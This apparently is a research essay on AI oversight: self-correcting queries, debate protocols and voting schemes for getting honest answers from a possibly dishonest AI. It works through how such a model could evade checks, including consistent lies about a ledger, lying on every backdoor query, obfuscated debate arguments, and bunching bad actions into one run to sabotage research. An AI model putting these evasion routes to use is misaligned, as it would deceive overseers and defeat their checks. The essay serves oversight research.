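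The questions have to disguise the original completely. Goldwasser and colleagues introduce self-correction with a program that adds and subtracts modulo n. To add x and y, the user draws a random u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, then asks it to add the results. This works in their example because they assume the faults are scattered at random. But x appears in one of the queries, so a program that fails whenever x is one of its inputs would fail in every trial. An overseer who changes the names and wording of a question but keeps its substance has the same problem.

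The bound also assumes a fixed solver, which the overseer can approximate by sending each query to a fresh copy of the model.

If the AI answers a random query dishonestly with probability ε, the chance of at least one dishonest reply among k queries is at most kε. A majority vote over many trials works if kε is below 1/2, that is, if ε is below 1/(2k). The overseer has to measure ε on the random queries, not on everyday questions.

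The overseer must be able to compute h(x) from the k replies when all of them are honest. This computation must be easy, since otherwise the overseer might as well answer x without the AI. The overseer must also be able to trust the computation. If another AI combined the replies, it would need to know x, and it could be dishonest about that particular question.

The rule has to hold for the AI's honest answers as well as for the facts. The populations of two towns add up to their combined population, but an AI's best guesses might be 40,000 for one town, 25,000 for the other and 70,000 for both. Subtracting 25,000 from 70,000 gives 45,000, but the AI's honest answer for the first town is 40,000.

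Finally, the vote produces the consistent set of answers nearest to the AI's replies, where "consistent" means that the recovery rule holds throughout. The proof assumes that this set is the honest one, so the overseer needs some other reason to believe it is, such as a few known answers that a false set would probably contradict.

### The arithmetic at 1% dishonesty

Suppose the AI is dishonest on 1% of the random queries and the recovery rule needs 11 replies, as Lipton's does for a polynomial of degree 10. One trial then fails at most 11% of the time. The overseer runs 15 independent trials, which take 165 queries, and accepts the majority answer. That answer can be wrong only if at least eight trials fail, which has a binomial probability of at most about 1 in 15,000.

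The limit of 1/(2k) is about 4.5% here. If the AI is dishonest on 4% of queries, a trial can fail 44% of the time, and Hoeffding's inequality calls for 1,280 trials, or 14,080 queries, to bring the risk below 1 in 10,000. At 5%, this argument gives no guarantee at all. (Polynomials have better correctors, but they use structure that other questions may lack.)

The result also depends on how well the overseer knows the AI's rate of dishonesty. An AI that is dishonest on more than 1% of queries might pass a test by luck. To limit the chance of this to 1 in 15,000, the overseer would have to grade the replies to 957 random queries and find them all honest.

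### A ledger

Suppose an AI has read a ledger of payments, and an overseer who no longer has the ledger wants to know the amount of entry i. The overseer tosses a coin for each entry to choose a random set S and asks the AI for the set's total. The overseer then asks for the total of the same set with entry i added if it was missing, or removed if it was there. Each set on its own is uniformly random, whatever i is. Subtracting the total without entry i from the total with it gives the amount.

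Take a ledger with three entries, 40, 25 and 60, and an AI that wants the overseer to believe that entry 2 is 35. The table shows honest totals and two ways of lying:

| Other entries in the set | Total without entry 2 | Total with entry 2 (honest) | With entry 2 (one lie) | With entry 2 (consistent lie) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 25 | 35 | 35 |
| 1 | 40 | 65 | 65 | 75 |
| 3 | 60 | 85 | 85 | 95 |
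| 1 and 3 | 100 | 125 | 125 | 135 |

If the AI lies only when asked about entry 2 alone, the subtraction gives 35 in the top row and 25 in the other three, so the vote returns 25. In a ledger of 20 entries, a single lie like this makes the subtraction wrong for only 2 of the 1,048,576 choices of S.

To change the outcome of the vote, the AI must lie about at least a quarter of all sets. The sets form pairs, one with entry 2 and one without, and the AI must spoil at least half of these pairs. Each lie spoils only the pair that contains the set it is about. If the AI's answers also have to agree with each other, it must lie about every set that contains entry 2, which is half of all sets, as with the false entry in the table of coin tosses. That is above the limit of 1/4, and every trial then returns 35.

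Consistency checks won't reveal the consistent lie, because its totals are exactly right for a different ledger. But any two different ledgers give different totals for at least half of all sets. If they differ on some entry, each set without that entry can be paired with the same set plus the entry. Adding the entry changes the gap between the two ledgers' totals, so the gap can't be zero for both sets in a pair. An AI therefore can't make a false ledger harder to catch by adding a second false entry that offsets the first.

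Someone who has the real ledger for a short time can prepare a test by adding up 17 secret random sets as they read through it and keeping only the totals. An AI that answers from a false ledger gets all 17 right with probability at most 1 in 131,072. An AI that lies about a quarter of all sets in any other pattern passes with probability below 1%. The AI can't tell any single test question from one of the corrector's queries, so it can't save its honest answers for the test.

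### From payments to backdoors

An overseer can treat any list of yes/no questions as a ledger. Suppose an AI has written a 1,000-file program, and the overseer wants to know whether file 312 contains a backdoor. The overseer can ask how many files in a random set contain a backdoor, then ask again after adding file 312 to the set, or removing it if it was already there.

This seems to help against a model that controls which questions it fails on, which is UK AISI's concern. If the model lied only when asked about a single file, the vote would correct it. But every query here is about backdoors, so a model that lies on 0.01% of everyday questions could lie on all of these queries, and no one could tell from its everyday answers.

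The counts are also harder to get right than a single yes or no. A random set contains about 500 files. If each fresh copy of the model misjudges any given file with probability 1 in 1,000, it judges all 500 correctly only about 61% of the time. A model that never lies could therefore get up to 39% of its counts wrong, which is above the limit of 1/4.

### "Is this plan safe?"

For a free-form question, most of the conditions have no known counterpart. Random queries can be constructed formally, but the construction is impractical. A plan of 1,000 characters takes 8,000 bits, and some polynomial of degree at most 8,000 gives the right verdict on every text of that length. Lipton's method would require the polynomial's values at 8,001 random points, and the permitted dishonesty rate would be about 1 in 16,000. Each value combines the verdicts on up to 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ texts, so no AI could compute such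 values for an arbitrary set of verdicts, and nobody could grade the replies.

An overseer can ask an AI about other plans, but no known rule recovers the verdict on the plan being judged from those answers. For example, a bucket may safely hold bleach or ammonia, but not both. The overseer could instead ask about each step of the plan. Those questions are relevant to the verdict, but their distribution depends on the plan, so the AI could be dishonest about exactly those steps.

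It is also unclear what would count as a consistent set of safety verdicts. Suppose people understand "safe" in two ways that lead to different verdicts on 1% of plans. By the argument about two functions that fit equally well, no corrector that works from the answers alone can reliably recover the right verdicts under both readings once the dishonesty rate exceeds 0.5%. In the ledger, by contrast, any two candidates differ on at least half of the questions.

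Asking for a risk score instead of a yes or no doesn't remove this difficulty. Goldwasser and colleagues compare two polynomials on a ball of radius 1. One is zero everywhere, and the other is a power of 1 − |x|², where |x| is the distance from the centre. In 400 dimensions and at degree 4, their values differ by 1/400 or more at only about 1 in 28,000 random points, yet they differ by 1 at the centre. An overseer who gets only approximate answers at random points can't tell whether the value at the centre is 0 or 1.

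Goldwasser and colleagues say they know of no general definition of the data for which their kind of defence is possible. They leave open whether this defence covers broader families that are common in practice. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of research problems, also includes the question of when defence against backdoors is possible. Of the conditions above, only the requirement that the solver be fixed applies directly to questions about plans, because it concerns the AI and not the question.

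### A false answer that survives correction

Suppose the AI misread entry 2 of the ledger as 35 and believes it. Every total it reports is then honest, and the corrector returns the AI's honest answer, 35, which is wrong. An AI that knows the amount is 25 but consistently lies that it is 35 gives the same replies, so no procedure that sees only the replies can tell the two apart.

The secret totals would probably expose both, because they measure correctness. This protects an overseer who wants the true amount, but one mistaken belief is enough to disqualify an honest AI. An overseer who wanted only the AI's sincere estimate could still use the corrector on that AI, but could not confirm from its answers that it was sincere.

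Researchers often avoid this problem by aiming for correctness. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) defines honesty as giving correct answers. UK AISI would like a weaker definition, because a guarantee of correctness doesn't cover problems that have no perfect answer, while a guarantee of honesty could still ensure that the model gives its best guess. It tentatively proposes that no small circuit of a certain kind should be much better than chance at distinguishing correct runs of a computation from incorrect ones. The idea seems to be that if a model could detect a wrong answer, such a circuit could too.

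### Choosing the questions in advance

The best reason to want a random self-reduction for AI oversight is that it lets the overseer choose the distribution of the queries. Normally a developer tests a model on one set of questions, and users then ask others. Buhl and colleagues deal with this by continuing to train the model while it is in use, so that its error rate doesn't drift as the questions change. They say this works only where a few errors can do little harm.

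With a random self-reduction, each query has the same distribution however users' questions change, even if an adversary chooses them. Before release, the developer can therefore generate as many queries as needed and train and test the model on exactly the kind the corrector will send. Slow, expensive grading is acceptable because the same 957 graded queries can support any number of later corrections, as long as the model doesn't change.

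The questions must have answers that human judges can grade. Buhl and colleagues expect the judges' random errors to average out during training, so they are more concerned about systematic errors. They suggest comparing the judges' grades with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but warn that judges who do well there may not do well on questions whose answers nobody can verify. UK AISI adds that human biases are highly correlated across judges and over time, so adding judges may only repeat the same mistakes.

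For example, all the graders might count refunds as payments in the ledger. Training would then reward the AI for doing the same, and the corrector's trials would agree on the wrong amount. The case for self-correction is therefore strong for questions like the ledger's, which can be graded with only the records and some addition, but weak for plans, because nobody can grade the only random queries with a recovery rule.

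### Shorter queries and imperfect rules

The queries don't have to be exactly uniform. In a long ledger, the overseer could include each entry with probability 10% instead of 50%, which makes the totals easier to compute and to grade. But the second query, which adds or removes entry i, is then nine times as likely as the first to be certain sets. It can therefore get a dishonest reply with probability up to 9ε, and a trial can fail with probability up to 10ε. The dishonesty rate must be below 5% instead of 25%, and a consistent lie about entry i requires false answers to only 10% of the queries. If the overseer includes each entry with probability q, for q up to 1/2, the limit is q/2, so it falls in proportion to the average length of the queries.

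The recovery rule can be imperfect too. Erata and colleagues define an approximate version in which the rule may fail for a small fraction of the random draws, and may not work reliably at all for a small fraction of the questions. Failed draws only add to the chance that a trial goes wrong. The excluded questions are more serious, because an overseer who asks one of them has no guarantee. Average-case guarantees have this same weakness, and self-correction was meant to remove it.

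### Restricting the subject

Correction also works only for questions that have the right structure, some of which are easy to state in plain English. Suppose five cups stand in a row, and a question lists 20 rearrangements and asks for the final order. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), which studies when language models can succeed without writing out their reasoning, uses a one-query reduction that applies to such problems.

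The overseer draws 21 random rearrangements, then replaces each step in the question with one combined move that reverses the previous random rearrangement, carries out the real step and applies the next random one. Over the full sequence, the random rearrangements cancel except for the first and last, which the overseer can undo. The 20 new steps are uniformly random even when taken together, so the query carries no information about the original. Because the method needs only one query, it works at any dishonesty rate below 1/2. But it requires every step to be reversible, which is often not true of the steps in a real plan.

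Even within the ledger, some questions are harder to correct than others. Two queries recover a single entry but not the total of entries 1 and 2. If S contains only entry 1, then switching both entries leaves only entry 2. The two totals are 40 and 25, and their difference doesn't determine the sum, 65. *Local Correction of Linear Functions over the Boolean Cube* (2024) credits Bafna, Srinivasan and Sudan with proving that, for real numbers, correcting arbitrary totals over n entries takes at least about log n queries if a fixed fraction of the answers can be wrong. *Low Degree Local Correction Over the Boolean Cube* (2024) proves, for error rates up to just under 1/4, that the number of queries doesn't have to grow with the ledger if the overseer needs totals only modulo a fixed number.

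### Permission to abstain

The corrector could also return an answer only when at least 12 of the 15 trials agree. In the example with 1% dishonesty and 11 queries, this lowers the chance of a wrong answer from 1 in 15,000 to about 1 in a billion, but the corrector would return nothing up to 7.4% of the time.

Abstaining helps even more when the overseer has underestimated the dishonesty rate. If each trial actually fails 40% of the time, a majority vote can be wrong 21% of the time, but the stricter rule is wrong at most 0.2% of the time. The stricter rule doesn't protect against a consistent falsehood, because then all 15 trials agree.

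An overseer deciding whether to allow an action can treat no answer as a refusal. This is safe if doing nothing is safe, but it will block some good actions. Buhl and colleagues accept a similar loss in the debate protocol they envision, which returns no answer when small changes in its probability estimates would change the result. They describe it as safe for all queries but useful only for the stable ones.

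## How close do existing oversight proposals come?

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. One system, here called Alice, supports a claim with simpler subclaims, and a second, Bob, disputes one of them. Alice breaks that subclaim down further, and they continue until the dispute is over a question that a human judge can answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The dispute might narrow to which version of a library the company runs, which the judge can check without reading the program.

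In a debate, a claim holds if Alice has a reply to every attack. Shamir's formulas describe the same kind of game, so a debate with perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE. But an isolated error is harder to catch in a debate than in sum-check, where checking a random point almost always exposes a false claim. The only flaw in a debate may be one false subclaim, which Bob has to find.

In *Debate update* (2020), Beth Barnes reported from experiments with human debaters that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Suppose Alice, the dishonest debater, claims that a huge number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both her and her opponent, Bob, that the claim is false, but neither can find the factors. Alice divides the numbers up to the square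 root into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these subclaims is false but not which, so he guesses a range, and Alice divides it into ten again. After six rounds there are a million possible final subclaims and only one is false, so Bob reaches it by guessing once in a million debates.

### Letting the opponent rewrite some answers

Debate also fails if the judges give wrong answers at the end. Irving suggested a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). He assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly under some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. Bob may then choose any set of questions whose total probability under μ is at most ε. Whenever the debate reaches a question in that set, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

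If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win at equilibrium exactly when some argument for her claim survives every such rewriting. At equilibrium, neither debater can do better by changing strategy. This protects against human error because Bob can choose the questions that people get wrong and put in the right answers. The debate then runs as if the judges made no mistakes, and Alice loses if her claim is false.

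For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can rewrite ten answers. If Alice's claim depends on a single answer, he rewrites it and wins. If it depends on a majority of 101 answers, she needs at least 61 in her favour to still have 51 after he rewrites ten.

The rewriting rule detects fragile conclusions but doesn't repair them. If Alice's claim depends on one answer, she loses the claim even if that answer is right, whereas a self-corrector would recover the right answer from other answers. The rule doesn't need the answers to have any mathematical structure, so Irving can apply it to ordinary questions.

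However, μ could be either the distribution of questions that people normally receive or the distribution of questions that trained debaters ask them, and these may be very different. If 90% of the debaters' questions fall within an unusual 1% of everyday questions, people could be right on 99% of everyday questions and wrong on most of the debaters' questions. Developers can observe the debaters' questions, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly. A random self-reduction avoids this mismatch because it fixes the distribution of the queries in advance.

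Bob's set is also far too large to write down. Irving would represent it with a frozen copy of Bob, as in cross-examination. For each question, the copy outputs whether Bob may rewrite the answer, and testing it on random questions from μ shows whether it allows rewrites too often. But the copy would have to work out in advance which answers will matter throughout the debate, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid that.

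### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, asked how to measure ε when many questions have no known answers to compare with. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which provides some evidence about ε if μ is known. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little. This finds the largest error rate they can guard against while the system remains useful, but people's real error rate may be higher.

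Dai also described a case in which Bob wins unless Alice can prove her claim without the judge's help. In this case, the judge is replaced with an oracle that determines which computer programs eventually halt, and the debate is about one program T. The answers that bear on T are a tiny fraction of all the oracle's answers, so Bob can rewrite all of them. The example assumes that Bob chooses which answers to rewrite after seeing the question, as he does in the version with a frozen copy.

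The objection is strong when few answers bear on a claim, as seems to be the case for most questions about plans. It fails for functions with a random self-reduction. Suppose the claim is about the permanent of a 10 × 10 matrix, and Alice uses Lipton's corrector to argue that most random lines through the matrix give her value. Each line uses 11 answers, so a set containing 1% of matrices can spoil at most 11% of the lines. Even if the judge errs on another 1% of matrices, at least 78% of the lines still give her value.

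### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with obfuscated arguments by no longer requiring Bob to locate the error. In their prover-estimator debate, Alice proposes subclaims and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She then breaks that subclaim into parts, and Bob estimates the probability of each part. Alice gains if these estimates imply a probability for the subclaim that differs from his earlier one in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates.

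In the factoring debate, Bob gives each range a 10% chance of containing the factor. Alice can't tell which range contains it either, so she has no reliable way to profit from his uncertainty. The paper proves that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob whose probabilities she can't distinguish from the truth on average. The bound on his computation, relative to hers, includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims per round, which is 262,144 when q is six. The proof uses the true answers to construct this Bob, so training would have to find him some other way.

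An honest Alice needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρδ. This must hold however the errors are correlated.

Suppose a conclusion needs all six of its subclaims to be true, and exactly one of them, chosen at random, fails each time. Each subclaim then fails with probability 1/6, but the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is 6. Now suppose the conclusion is that most of six drug studies found a benefit, and four did. An error in one of those four removes the majority. If the error is equally likely to be in any of them, each fails with probability 1/4, so ρ is 4. With 60 studies and 40 in favour, ten of the 40 must fail to remove the majority, so ρ is still 4.

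Stability stops Bob from denying a true claim by being slightly wrong about each of its subclaims. If the claim depends on all six subclaims being true, he can say that it is certainly false and still give each subclaim a probability of 5/6, as if exactly one had failed. His estimates are consistent, and Alice can show an error of only 1/6 on any subclaim. If he repeats this every round, the error soon becomes too small to matter. The protocol compensates by raising the stakes by a factor of ρ each round, which works if the argument is ρ-stable.

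With ρ = 4 and six rounds, training needs on the order of 4⁶ = 4,096 debates to get a useful signal. In the original form of debate with six subclaims per round, if Bob guessed, he would find a single hidden flaw once in 46,656 debates. As under the rewriting rule, Alice loses if she has only an unstable argument, even when her claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the argument is unstable.

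At equilibrium, their theorem guarantees correct answers on more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of questions, provided that nearly all questions have stable arguments that Alice can carry through. For ε = 1%, ρ = 4 and six rounds, it guarantees 95% accuracy if stability and Alice's ability to answer every subclaim each fail on at most one question in 1.6 million. The guarantee is an average over questions, so the remaining 5% could include the one about a backdoor. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't show the judge can pick the right debater on every question, and suggests that an average-case analysis is necessary.

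A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the first version's definition of stability. Between the two versions, Guan and Hou (2026) tested the protocol in *When Debate Fails*, using reading-comprehension questions and two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model. The models settled into uninformative strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. But the model was very small, and they trained Bob to match a stronger model's verdicts instead of using the protocol's rewards for him, so the experiment provides little evidence about how larger models would behave under the exact rules.

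### Making fragile arguments stable

UK AISI's list of open problems includes how to turn unstable arguments into stable ones, as error correction does for computations. John von Neumann showed in the 1950s that one can build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by repeating each step and taking a majority vote. If three copies of a step each fail independently with probability 1%, a majority of them fails about 0.03% of the time.

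The counterpart in an argument would be several independent pieces of evidence for each step, but some steps don't allow this. For example, an argument may begin by spelling out what the question means, and if that interpretation is wrong, further evidence only supports an answer to the wrong question. UK AISI expects most real arguments to contain at least one such step. It hopes to prove that a weaker form of stability is enough to rule out intentional mistakes, which it expects to do more damage than accidental ones.

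The algebra behind self-correction offers a formal way to produce the extra evidence. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a shorter account of the protocol, Irving noted that extending a problem to a multilinear polynomial over a finite field always supplies plenty of independent evidence. He called this silly, and the theorem excludes it by requiring that Alice can answer the subclaims. The polynomial for safety verdicts on plans failed for the same reason.

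### Where a single error does little harm

In their safety case, Buhl and colleagues accept an average guarantee and restrict what the AI can do. The agent does AI research in an offline datacentre for, say, 12 hours and sends out something like a research paper. The developer then resets the datacentre. They argue that sabotaging the research would require a minimum number of bad actions, and that the agent's error rate is too low for it to take that many in one run.

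Suppose a run has 100 actions, sabotage takes ten bad ones, and the average error rate is 1%. If errors were independent, ten or more would occur in about one run in 13 million. But an agent that controls where it fails could behave perfectly in nine runs and take ten bad actions in the tenth. Its average error rate would still be 1%, but its sabotage would succeed in 10% of runs, the maximum under Markov's inequality. Resetting the datacentre makes it harder for runs to coordinate but doesn't prevent errors from bunching within one run. Retraining the agent as it works would help, but only with errors that the debates catch.

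The final paper gets a stricter check. A version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper n times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate independently passed a false paper 10% of the time, five debates would let through one in 100,000 false papers. But all five debates are about the same paper, so a flaw that the checker can't recognise could pass every time. UK AISI's earlier suggestion of averaging over many outputs has the same weakness.

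Retraining would come too late when a single action could be catastrophic. For such cases, Buhl and colleagues suggest debating many candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, but they expect this to solve only part of the problem.

### Voting among agents

In 2016, Christiano proposed a form of voting called reliability amplification. Three agents drawn at random discuss a decision, propose one action each and vote on the proposals. If each agent is independently malicious with probability 1%, two or more are malicious only about 0.03% of the time. When only one is malicious, the two good agents can outvote it if they recognise each other's proposals as good.

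This calculation requires a good agent to be good on every input, so that the only randomness is in which agents the user draws. Self-correctors solve the problem of failures on a small fraction of inputs, which Christiano treated as a separate problem and called security amplification.

Voting is also harder when a question has many acceptable answers. If an agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one, and agents can't recognise each other's good answers, voting can't reduce the 1% risk. A self-corrector avoids this difficulty because all its successful trials give the same value.

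### Evidence that fails together

Developers who can't correct an AI's answer might instead gather many separate reasons to trust it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers AI agents that research whether the next model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and imagines that they produce ten papers, all concluding that it isn't. If each paper would miss the problem 30% of the time, and independently, all ten would miss it about six times in a million. But if the papers share an assumption about how models behave, and would all miss the problem if that assumption were false, then a 10% chance that it is false leaves at least a 10% chance that all ten miss the problem.

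The agents may share weights and training data, the human reviewers may share biases, and the papers may share methods. Comparing papers two at a time won't always reveal such links. For example, if two results are independent random bits and a third is their parity, any two of the three are independent, but together those two determine the third. Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate and similar protocols have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain subclaims that are correlated like this.

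Research papers, unlike a self-corrector's trials, aren't guaranteed to be independent of one another. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring those studies by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. This would leave fewer results to combine, but if the original papers shared a mistake, the condensed studies could score well by repeating it.
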